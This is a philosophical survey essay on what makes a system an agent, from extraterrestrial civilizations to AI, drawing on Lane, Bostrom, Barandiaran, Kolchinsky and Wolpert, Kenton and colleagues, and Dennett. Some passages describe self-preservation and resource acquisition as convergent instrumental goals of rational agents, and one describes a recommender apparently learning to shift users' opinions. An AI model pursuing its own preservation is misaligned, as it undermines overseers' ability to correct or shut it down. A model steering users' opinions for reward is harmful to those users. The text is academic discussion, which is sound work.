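# Agency and higher-order cognition in non-human intelligences, and whether a rational agent can be treated as one actor

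## The question and the definitions that raised it

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. The standard case is a human being, but biologists, economists and computer scientists also use the word for animals, ant colonies, companies, states and AI systems. Some writers extend it to extraterrestrial civilizations, meaning any technological intelligence from beyond Earth, whether a society, a machine or a single being. The word is useful because knowing a system's goal helps people predict what it will do. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can guess a good deal about its next move without reading its code.

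Many of these systems consist of parts that have their own goals, such as factions in a state, departments in a company, or workers in a colony. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether an observer can still treat the whole as one actor with one set of goals and beliefs. The question is harder to answer for a system that nobody has ever encountered.

### Predicting a stranger

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has faced that harder case from the start. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that an advanced civilization would have opened a channel to welcome newcomers into a "community of intelligence". Astronomers have searched on and off since 1960 and have found no such signal. William C. Lane argues in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (2025, European Journal for Philosophy of Science) that the idea was badly founded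 because Cocconi and Morrison attributed their own values to an entity they knew nothing about. Intelligence analysts call this mistake the mirror-image fallacy.

Lane has a positive reason to expect strangeness as well. He takes from the astrobiologist Nathalie Cabrol the principle that life and its planet shape each other from the very first moment, so that every inhabited planet runs its own unrepeatable experiment. The result might have another biochemistry, or might have stopped being biological long ago. What SETI needs, on his view, is a theory of behaviour that does not rest on traits which some civilizations have and others lack. (His paper as a whole defends the claim that such a civilization may be active on Earth as a hypothesis fit for rational discussion. The definitions do not depend on that claim, and a reader can accept either without the other.)

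In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave much the same warning about artificial minds. He argued that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, and that people misjudge how small because they have only ever compared humans with humans. His example, borrowed from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, without considering what a giant insect would find attractive.

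Bostrom grants that an evolved alien would probably care about some familiar things, such as food, injury, predators and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Since Lane wants to cover machine civilizations too, he cannot rely on evolution to infer likely motives.

Bostrom lists at least three ways to predict what a very intelligent artificial agent will pursue. An observer may know what its designers wanted and trust that they succeeded. If the agent is a copy of a human mind, the observer may expect it to have inherited human motives. Or the observer may work out which intermediate aims would help with almost any goal, and expect a capable agent to pursue those. For an unknown civilization, nobody has the designers' plans or the mind that was copied, so only the third method is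 left, and Lane uses it.

### From agent to rational agent

Lane lists characteristics that any extraterrestrial civilization would likely have. It would be an agent, which he defines as "a physical system that can perceive and shape its environment" and can act to achieve a specific goal. The definition does not mention bodies, brains, language or consciousness, and it leaves open what counts as having a goal. A thermostat senses a room's temperature and changes it toward a set point, but whether it is an agent depends on whether that counts as having a goal.

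Lane next defines cognition as the "acquisition, organization, and usage of knowledge inherent in every living organism", wording he takes from work on exopsychology, the study of how extraterrestrial minds might work and how humans picture them. Taken literally, the definition implies that bacteria have cognition. It does not restrict cognition to organisms, and Lane plainly does not mean it to, because he also holds that any artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental skills) would be a rational agent.

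Lane defines higher-order cognition as cognition that works effectively across a wide range of situations and environments, "both physical and social". A human being meets this definition, but a bacterium that follows a sugar gradient does not, because it uses information well in only one kind of setting. Lane sets no threshold between the two. He also allows that a civilization might be one very long-lived individual, which is a little hard to reconcile with the word "social", since it is not obvious what range of social situations a solitary being would have faced.

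Finally, a rational agent is an agent whose behaviour is shaped "at least in part" by higher-order cognition. This condition is weak, because an agent can meet it and still be impulsive, stubborn or badly mistaken. Lane sometimes uses "rational" more strictly. Elsewhere in the paper he argues that a civilization which destroyed itself would have to be irrational, because it failed to recognize an existential threat or refused to act on it. But an agent whose behaviour is only partly under the control of broad intelligence could do the same and still be a rational agent by his definition. An observer who knows that a civilization meets the definition therefore knows that it can think, but knows much less about how far thinking controls its behaviour.

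Lane divides a rational agent's goals into ultimate and instrumental ones. Ultimate goals are ends the agent values intrinsically, whether or not it could state them. Lane says we can know nothing about the ultimate goals of an extraterrestrial civilization. Instrumental goals are ends an agent pursues because they help it achieve its ultimate goals. Lane calls two of these, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, convergent, meaning that rational agents share them because they are essential to achieving any goals at all, including unselfish ones. He draws here on Bostrom's later work, which is more cautious. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

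### Utility, risk and instrumental goals: a small example

Suppose a survey robot on a distant moon has one ultimate goal, to map craters. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, including the ridge ahead, the craters and the sunlight on its panels. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. This robot's function counts the craters it ends up mapping. The robot does not know for certain what will follow from an action, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

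If the robot crosses the ridge at once, it has an 80% chance of mapping 100 craters and a 20% chance of running out of battery before it maps any. The expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If it recharges first, it loses some time but crosses safely and maps 90 craters for certain. Since 90 is more than 80, it recharges.

The robot's utility function does not include a charged battery. Recharging is an instrumental goal, and a robot with a different ultimate goal, such as collecting dust or measuring moonquakes, would have the same reason to keep its battery charged. But a robot whose only aim is to send a single message this minute gains nothing from still working tomorrow, which is why Bostrom derives the instrumental reason for self-preservation from goals that extend some way into the future.

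Suppose recharging takes longer and leaves time for only 70 craters. The robot that counts craters will cross, because it can expect 80 craters by crossing and only 70 by recharging. A second robot also prefers more craters to fewer, but its utility is the square root of the number, so each further crater adds less than the one before. For this robot, crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and recharging is worth about 8.4, so it recharges. The two robots have the same goal and the same information but differ in their appetite for risk, so an observer who knew only the goal could not say which of them would cross.

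Decision theorists use "rational agent" more strictly than Lane does, to mean an agent whose choices fit consistent preferences. At a minimum, such preferences do not run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and in the stronger sense they also rank every pair of options. If an agent's choices among gambles meet these conditions and a few more, an observer can describe it as maximizing expected utility, even if it contains no explicit utility function. Lane would count a creature with broad intelligence and circular preferences as a rational agent, but a decision theorist would not.

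### The unity assumption

The robot has a single utility function, but a civilization with billions of members may not. Lane addresses this right after defining an agent. He writes that calling a civilization an agent does not imply "the absence of divisions (or even politics) within it", only that the civilization would "behave as a unified agent in its external activities".

His one reason is that without the assumption there would be "too many degrees of speculative freedom to frame a meaningful theory". If the agent is a single actor, a theorist has only one set of goals to guess at, and the argument from convergent goals is supposed to make even that guess unnecessary. With the three factions in the example, the theorist has to guess what each of them wants, how much power each has, and what rule they use to settle their differences. Some combination of these guesses would fit almost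 any behaviour, so the theory would rule out very little.

That is a good reason for a theorist to want the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true of any civilization, and Lane does not offer it as evidence. His own paper describes a case in which unity would break down. He argues that colonies far from one another would probably grow apart genetically, culturally and commercially, and could come to fear destruction by each other. The word "civilization" would then cover several agents. Lane uses this danger to explain why an advanced civilization would not colonize widely. His explanation assumes that the civilization would foresee the split and avoid it, which it could do only if it were already fairly unified.

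Lane's earlier manuscript, *Self-Preservation and Information*, which PhilArchive lists as *A Hypothesis of Extraterrestrial Behavior (2nd edition)* (2023), describes a civilization as a "teleonomic agent", one that acts with apparent purpose upon and in its environment. Humans, animals, corporations and governments are all teleonomic agents. If corporations and governments qualify, the unity required must be compatible with a great deal of infighting, since governments with feuding ministries still sign treaties. The manuscript requires only that a civilization "can respond to its environment as an entity", a capacity it might not use on a given occasion. By 2025 the sentence had become a claim about how the civilization would behave. Where the published paper uses "rational agent", the manuscript uses "intelligent agent", meaning a teleonomic agent that uses higher-order cognition to regulate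 its behaviour and shape its environment. Because humans are agents of this sort, Lane allows human behaviour as a check on whether his conclusions are plausible, but never as their basis.

Lane's manuscript also imagines a civilization divided between two groups that run its search for others. Defenders care mainly about survival, while Explorers accept that survival comes first but mainly want information. Defenders would veto any deliberate signal to the stars, and both groups would agree to gather information by passive and covert means. An outsider would see one consistent policy of silence and watching. The example shows that a divided civilization can look unified from outside, but Lane stipulates that the groups already agree on what matters most and that the veto holds. If the Defenders had no veto, or the Explorers had their own transmitter, the outsider might see something else.

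The January 2025 preprint of the published paper, *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, defines a rational agent as a system that uses higher-order cognition to shape its environment to achieve specific goals, without mentioning unity. But Lane reasons from this definition to self-preservation and resources in the same way, and still considers what "it", the civilization, would want, so the argument assumes unity even when Lane doesn't state it.

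Lane grants that a civilization may have internal politics, citing Jason Lindsey's *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* (2022). Lindsey argues that, if extraterrestrials developed in patterns like ours, many explanations of their silence mistakenly assume a unified rational actor. He adds that we probably cannot predict what would be rational for them without knowing how much risk they would accept.

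### Three disputes

What makes a system an agent is unsettled, and Lane's two wordings suggest different answers. "Act to achieve a specific goal" suggests that the goal is a fact about the physical system that a close enough examination would reveal. "Apparent purpose" suggests that agency depends at least partly on how an observer finds it useful to describe the system. The thermostat easily counts as an agent on a generous version of the second view, but its status is doubtful on most versions of the first.

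Definitions of higher-order cognition also differ. Lane defines it by breadth, while others mean metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own cognition. A system can have one without the other. An animal might cope with a great variety of situations without ever assessing its own knowledge, while a program might track its own uncertainty very well inside one narrow task. Which of them has higher-order cognition depends on the definition, as does which systems are rational agents in Lane's sense.

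The remaining dispute is whether a theorist may assume that an agent made of many parts is unified, or has to show it case by case. For some possible minds, it is unclear where one agent stops and the next begins. Bostrom points out that advanced software agents could copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, until a population of them worked more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to identify the individuals in such a soup by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, two factions with different final goals would be two agents however closely they cooperated, so a civilization would be unified only if its parts already shared the same final goals.

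## Agency as a property of the physical system

Lane defines an agent as a physical system that can act to achieve a goal, but does not explain how to check whether a system has a goal. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or something observers only ascribe to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is closer to the second view. Others think that agency depends on how the system works, and that an experiment could in principle detect it.

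The best examples for treating agency as a physical property are pairs of things that look alike but work differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A plumber's plug would block it no better, but if the pipe were wider, the plumber would fetch a bigger plug, while the rock would stay as it was. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares a person diving into the ocean with a person falling off a cliff. Apart from a split second at the start, the two bodies move in almost the same way, but only the diver has acted. These differences would exist even if nobody were there to describe them. If a physical test could detect them, it would also suit the study of unknown civilizations, because it would not have to assume a human body or human values.

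### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues thought that most definitions of agency defined one vague word with several others. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, for instance, describes an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. That helps only a reader who already knows what perceiving and acting are, and Lane's definition has the same problem. Barandiaran and colleagues instead give three conditions. They consider each necessary and find it hard to imagine a system that meets all three but is not an agent.

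*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water around it, so its boundary does not depend on anyone's interests. The argument given for this condition is a regress. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must, because the regress would also stop if living observers drew their own boundaries and then those of clocks and robots.

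*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo events. Two simple definitions of this asymmetry have been considered and rejected. The agent cannot be defined as the side of an interaction that supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements. Nor can it be defined as the side whose changes statistically come first, because gravity and air dominate nearly all of a dive, just as they do a fall.

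They settled on a weaker account. A system and its environment always affect each other, which they write as dS/dt = F(S, E) for the state of the system and dE/dt = G(S, E) for the state of the environment. Both equations hold under certain background conditions, such as standing on solid ground. An agent can, at least sometimes, change some of those conditions from within, written as Δp = H(S), where p stands for the conditions it can change. The diver's legs change one condition, contact with the ground, and the rest of the motion follows from the laws of physics.

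*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because they do not aim at anything. A planet has no such standard because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, whereas a cell must keep certain reactions going or fall apart, which gives it a standard that no designer imposed. An agent must also be the source of the activity that meets the standard. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies the kitten's own need, but the kitten is not the agent because the mother provides the warmth.

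Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organization that would satisfy all three conditions. It is a network in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going. A living thing that regulates itself in this way is therefore an agent, but an agent need not be alive. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits.

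Barandiaran (2025) makes a bolder claim in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. He argues that self-maintaining systems which stay far from physical equilibrium are the basis for a distinct form of causation, in which actions take the place of events and norms take the place of laws. The three conditions do not depend on this claim, so a reader who doubts it can still use them.

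### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turn a similar idea into a measurement. Two things carry information about each other when their states correlate, even if the correlation makes no difference to either. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a system has 1 bit of information about which. If it also has 1,000 bits about its surroundings that do not affect its survival, only 1 of its 1,001 bits is meaningful to it.

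To find the meaningful part, a researcher divides the world into a system and its environment, picks a stretch of time, and chooses a measure of viability, or how well the system has kept itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy. Entropy is high when a system could be in almost any arrangement and low when only a few arrangements are likely. For every arrangement of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms that makes a living bacterium, there are around 2^46,000,000 that don't, so a bacterium with very high entropy is almost certainly dead.

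The researcher then scrambles the correlations. The systems and the environments stay as they were, but which system goes with which environment becomes random. The real and the scrambled versions both run forward to the end of the chosen period, and the value of the information is the difference in viability between them:

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

Here S is the system's final entropy. Rocks swapped between fields are no closer to being dust after a year than they would have been anyway, so their information has almost no value. By contrast, a bird that has hidden food cannot find its stores if it is moved to a random part of the forest, and is more likely to die. Hurricanes are a harder case, because a flow of energy from warm sea to cold air sustains them, a little as food sustains a bird. But a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air is in much the same condition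 an hour later, because it needs energy but not information about where the energy is.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only some of the information, by making certain states of the environment indistinguishable to the system, and look for the most they can scramble without making the system less able to survive. In one computer model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It eats once it is within one place of the food, and it almost certainly dies if it goes too long without eating.

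Food in any of the three middle places is already within reach, so the agent does not need to tell those places apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end (probability 1/5), at the right end (1/5) or somewhere in the middle (3/5), which takes about 1.37 bits. The remaining 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits after five time steps.

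The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better without that information, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such behaviour pathological. The word fits less well for a worker honeybee that detects an intruder, stings it and dies. The bee's information has negative value if the system is the bee, but probably positive value if the system is the colony. The measurement is objective once someone has chosen a system, but choosing a different system can change whether the value is positive or negative.

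### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. Their definition does not include survival.

Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can choose left or right. It goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. An experimenter could find out whether the mouse is an agent, and what it is after, as follows.

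1. Watch what the mouse does. Choosing right gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it 30%. It chooses right.
2. Change what its choices lead to, and give it enough trials to learn of the change. If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, choosing left gives the 70% chance, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice now sends it the wrong way three times in four. A wind-up toy that always rolls right will keep rolling right.
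3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and move the cheese again. If its choices still change with the cheese, they change for some reason other than what they bring about, and the test does not count them as decisions.
4. Restore the effect of choosing, but make cheese equally likely on every square, and change the ice again. A mouse that wants only cheese now has no reason to adjust to the ice. Being on a particular square was an instrumental goal. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so getting the cheese counts as an ultimate goal.

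The last step shows how to separate ultimate from instrumental goals by experiment. Lane thinks that nobody can know the ultimate goals of an extraterrestrial civilization, and the example shows why they would be hard to learn. The experimenter has to control the consequences of the subject's actions and make sure that the subject knows about each change, and astronomers can't do either with a telescope.

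The test can also reveal influence that a designer did not expect. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If its designers fit that model to the past clicks of real users, a change in how people's opinions respond to content will change the model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By the causal test, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although earlier researchers had concluded that a system rewarded this way has no incentive to change them.

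Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Experimenters must be able to set every relevant mechanism as they like. Agents must choose the best available policy in every situation and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Such an agent is much closer to the decision theorist's rational agent than to Lane's. A stubborn or confused agent might ignore a change it knew about, and an experimenter could then fail to recognize it as an agent.

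### A thermostat, a bacterium and a state

A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it switches the heater on and off. But its makers decided where the device begins and ends, and its owner chooses the set point. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system that satisfies only norms imposed from outside should not count as a model of agency. Scrambling the thermostat's input leads to a similar conclusion. If it receives false temperature readings for a year, it will heat the house badly but remain about as intact as before. The result might be different over ten years if owners throw out thermostats that don't work.

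Kenton and colleagues illustrate the causal test with a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Had the designers known about the alteration, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that learn from rewards, and conclude that the training process is an agent but the policy it produces, once frozen, generally is not. A language model can be an exception, because even with frozen weights it can read that a button now does the opposite of what it did before and stop pressing it.

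The bacterium is the standard case of a minimal agent. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and regulates that movement in ways that keep it alive, so it meets all three conditions. It also needs the information it gathers, because scrambling the flow of information from the water to the cell would make it swim in directions unrelated to the food.

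A bacterium that follows a fixed rule would fail the causal test. If the sugar stopped being nourishing, the bacterium would keep swimming toward it and starve, much as the thermostat keeps cooling the cold room. Its descendants might evolve a different rule, in which case the bacterium together with natural selection would pass. But in the example that Barandiaran and colleagues use, swimming depends on metabolism, so the bacterium might change its behaviour once the sugar no longer fed it, and would then pass within its own lifetime.

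A state is a network of processes that support one another. Taxes pay for courts and police, who protect the economy that the state taxes, and none of these would last long without the others. Barandiaran and colleagues say they have not addressed collective agency, but their conditions leave room for it. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that this kind of approach can show that systems containing humans are autonomous agents, whereas one that defines agency by intentions cannot.

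States probably need information too, since a government that received random harvest figures and random intelligence reports would be more likely to fall. But it is hard to say what counts as a state's survival. After a conquest, most of the people and buildings may still be there, so entropy might hardly change even though the state has ceased to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity. They offer an alternative measure, the probability that the system is still in a specified set of viable configurations, but someone would have to decide which configurations belong in that set.

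The causal test is easier for a state than for a bacterium. If a tariff stopped winning concessions and began to provoke retaliation, a government that learned of this would probably change the tariff.

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that the authors give themselves. The other verdicts apply their criteria.

| | Three conditions (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Scrambling (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | Changed effects (Kenton and colleagues) |
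|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: its boundary and its norm come from outside | Information has almost no value to the device over a year | No by itself; yes together with its designers* |
| Bacterium that swims toward food | Yes* | Information about food helps to keep it alive* | Yes if its swimming responds to its metabolism; otherwise only together with natural selection |
| State | Probably yes | Information probably has value, once someone defines survival | Yes, if the government learns of the change and adapts |

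The tests agree fairly well. The thermostat, considered by itself over a short period, is not an agent under any of them, and a state passes all three with qualifications. This is some evidence that the tests identify something real. The evidence would be stronger if the tests were more independent, but the three conditions and the scrambling measure are both based on the idea that an agent keeps itself in existence.

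### Degrees of agency

Because so many verdicts on whether a system is an agent are qualified, it may be a mistake to insist on a yes or a no. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. The paper adapts its autonomy scale from one that engineers use for self-driving cars, and a system at the bottom of the scale depends entirely on the person or group it works for. Each system then has a profile instead of a single label, and the paper gives profiles for the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car and two language-model systems.

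Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a human's. A robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. They contrast their account with the view that agency requires intentions based on beliefs and desires, which they associate with the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), among others. That view would be harder to apply to a stranger, since an observer would first have to establish that the stranger had beliefs and desires.

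Kenton and colleagues list six properties that the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) uses to describe goal-directed systems: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. They remark that Ngo has in mind something much more strongly agentic than their definition requires. The mouse can meet their definition without having any of these properties in any demanding sense.

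Coherence is the item that matters for unity. Lane first calls a civilization an agent and then adds the assumption that it behaves as a single actor. If coherence is a dimension of agency, these claims are not separate, and a civilization whose factions constantly undid each other's work would be less of an agent. An observer could still call it an agent, but could not assume that it was unified.

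Agency could be a physical property even though it comes in degrees, because temperature also comes in degrees and is a physical property. But temperature has one scale, while agency may have four or six, with no agreed way to combine them. There may be a fact about which of two systems is more autonomous and which is more general, but no further fact about which is more of an agent.

### What "physical" excludes

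Lane's definition begins with the words "a physical system", which exclude very little. Kolchinsky and Wolpert designed their method for any physical system, including a rock, a hurricane or "a sample from an alien planet", and they note that much of it would also work for any system that changes over time according to rules, physical or not. They distinguish birds from rocks by measurements, since both are physical. Kenton and colleagues define agents through variables and the causal links between them, so their test applies just as well to a character in a software simulation, where experiments are easy to run.

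A state may be a partial exception, because it exists partly in law. Its officials and buildings are physical, but which of them belong to the state depends on rules and on recognition by other states. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, distinguished an identity that a thing owns from one that others have loaned to it. A state seems to have some of the first kind, like a cell, and some of the second, like a clock. Taxation and policing would hold it together for a while even if no other government recognized it, but its borders and treaties depend on what others accept.

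### Whether the goals must be its own

The crater-mapping robot got its goal from its makers, and its battery level matters only because the robot has craters to map. If it does nothing to maintain its own organization, it is not an agent by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues. Many engineers would find this conclusion odd, and it raises a problem for Lane, who wants his theory to cover machine civilizations.

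A system's "own" goals, in this sense, need not be self-chosen. This answers the objection that nobody's goals are entirely their own, since natural selection gave the bacterium its standards just as engineers gave the robot its target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore a system's origin and history and look only at how it works now, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an agent may depend heavily on others for its development and evolution. They require that the system's present organization sustains the norm. A machine that repaired itself, found its own energy and adjusted its behaviour to stay in working order could meet that requirement even if engineers had built it. The condition therefore excludes many present artefacts but not all possible machines, and a machine civilization that had outlived its makers would probably qualify.

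The choice of definition also affects Lane's claim that all rational agents share the instrumental goal of self-preservation. If an agent is by definition a system that regulates itself so as to keep going, its tendency toward self-maintenance needs no argument, but the theory covers fewer systems. A probe built to send one message and burn up would not be an agent. On the causal definition it could be one, because it might change how it sent the message if the transmitter worked differently, and whether it had any reason to preserve itself would remain an open question.

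Whether a system's goals are its own matters less to someone who only wants to predict its behaviour. A chess program plays to win regardless of who gave it that aim. The causal definition therefore seems closer to what Lane needs, with self-maintenance as a property that an agent may also have.

### Where the system ends

All three tests require the researcher to know the system's boundary before scrambling its information or changing the effects of its actions. Barandiaran and colleagues at least offer a criterion, defining the system as a network of processes that depend on one another. But they admit that real cases are less clear-cut, and ask whether features of the environment that depend on the agent should count as part of it, and what status tools have. They also concede that modellers often choose what to treat as a change in background conditions and what as ordinary interaction,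 which makes the asymmetry condition less objective than it first appears.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and asks how they could exist inside a larger system whose laws are the same everywhere. A region that contains a human follows the same laws as an empty one. If those laws determine everything that happens, it is unclear in what sense the human makes anything happen. Biehl works with simple mathematical universes, including grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, and first asks which patterns in them count as entities.

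His answer is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Half a living organism is rarely found by itself, so finding one half makes it much more likely that the other half is there. Biehl applies this to patterns that extend through time as well as space. A method that picks out objects separately at each moment has trouble when two of them collide, because it does not determine which object after the collision is which object from before. He then defines action and perception for such entities, but his formal theory does not define the pursuit of goals, which is supposed to distinguish agents from entities that are not agents, such as soap bubbles.

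Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest another way to find boundaries: search for the division of the world and the timescale that maximize the amount of meaningful information. This might locate agents automatically. The search could well return several nested answers, since a cell, an animal and a colony of animals might each score highly. Barandiaran and colleagues expect something similar, because they think most natural agents involve several levels of self-maintenance at once.

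For a system with internal divisions, the researcher has to decide how finely to describe the inside as well as where to draw the outer boundary. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common design for AI systems, in which an "actor" program chooses actions and a "critic" program predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. The test identifies two agents with different objectives when the description includes variables for both parts, but a single agent that seeks reward when it includes fewer variables. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world.

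Kenton and colleagues' procedure has a different problem when separate agents want the same thing. It assigns decisions to agents by the objectives the decisions serve, so it treats a human and a robot that share one objective as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Bostrom's suggestion that individuals might be identified by their final values would have the same effect, but he proposed it for software minds that copy and merge, and treating those as one agent when they share values may be less of a mistake.

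Barandiaran and colleagues also require the agent as a whole to regulate its behaviour, a condition that bears on states in particular. A part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the rest of the system's condition, acts on the system like an outside constraint. If one office set a state's foreign policy and ignored the rest of the country, the agent by this standard would be the office, if anything, and not the state, though the state might look perfectly unified to a foreign observer. A state that set policy through bargaining among ministries, each responding to conditions at home, would have a better claim to be an agent, even if its policy was less consistent.

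## Agency as a way of describing a system

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a system is an agent to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour well by attributing goals and beliefs to it. On this view, its internal workings matter only through their effect on its behaviour. Similarly, a foreign government may not care whether one office or a bargain among ministries sets another state's policy, as long as it can predict what that state will do next.

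### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an early version of this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and a fuller one in *True Believers* (1981), where he describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but to predict what it would do when full of liquid helium, they would need physics.

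An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In a typical chess position, this narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour.

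The best argument for this view is that the stance captures something that even an observer with perfect knowledge of physics would miss without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that Martians clever enough to predict every human movement from physics would have no need to attribute beliefs to us. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other motions and had the same effect on the market. The Martians would not know this unless they also saw the motions as a way of ordering shares.

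The intentional stance can also save a great deal of calculation. Dennett imagines a human and a Martian listening as Mrs Gardner takes a phone call from her husband. He is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Dennett says that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

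The intentional stance is harder to apply to a completely unfamiliar agent. For humans, Dennett starts with a list of basic desires that includes survival, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. An observer who assumed that an extraterrestrial civilization had the same desires would commit the mirror-image fallacy. Although the definition of agency does not require an agent to be human, a first guess about what it wants can easily be based on human desires, and only the agent's behaviour could correct that guess.

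### Patterns and noise

If agency depends on a pattern in behaviour, we need a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates the difference with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program generated the pictures by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and adding random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black, ten white, repeat, with these exceptions" is much shorter if there are few exceptions, but the noisiest picture has so many that the description is no shorter than the list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

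Treating a system as an agent can make its behaviour much easier to predict. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Someone who recognized the computer could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

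Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella and bet on what she will do. They usually agree, but when they differ, each is sometimes right, and neither can find a way to improve his account. Even if Brown correctly predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not, Dennett argues, Brown's account need not be better overall, since Jones may have been right just as often elsewhere. Both patterns are real, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them describes her actual beliefs.

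This is a surprising claim about a person. But it does not make all interpretations equally good, because someone who bet on a pattern that did not exist would lose money.

### Comparing an agent with a device

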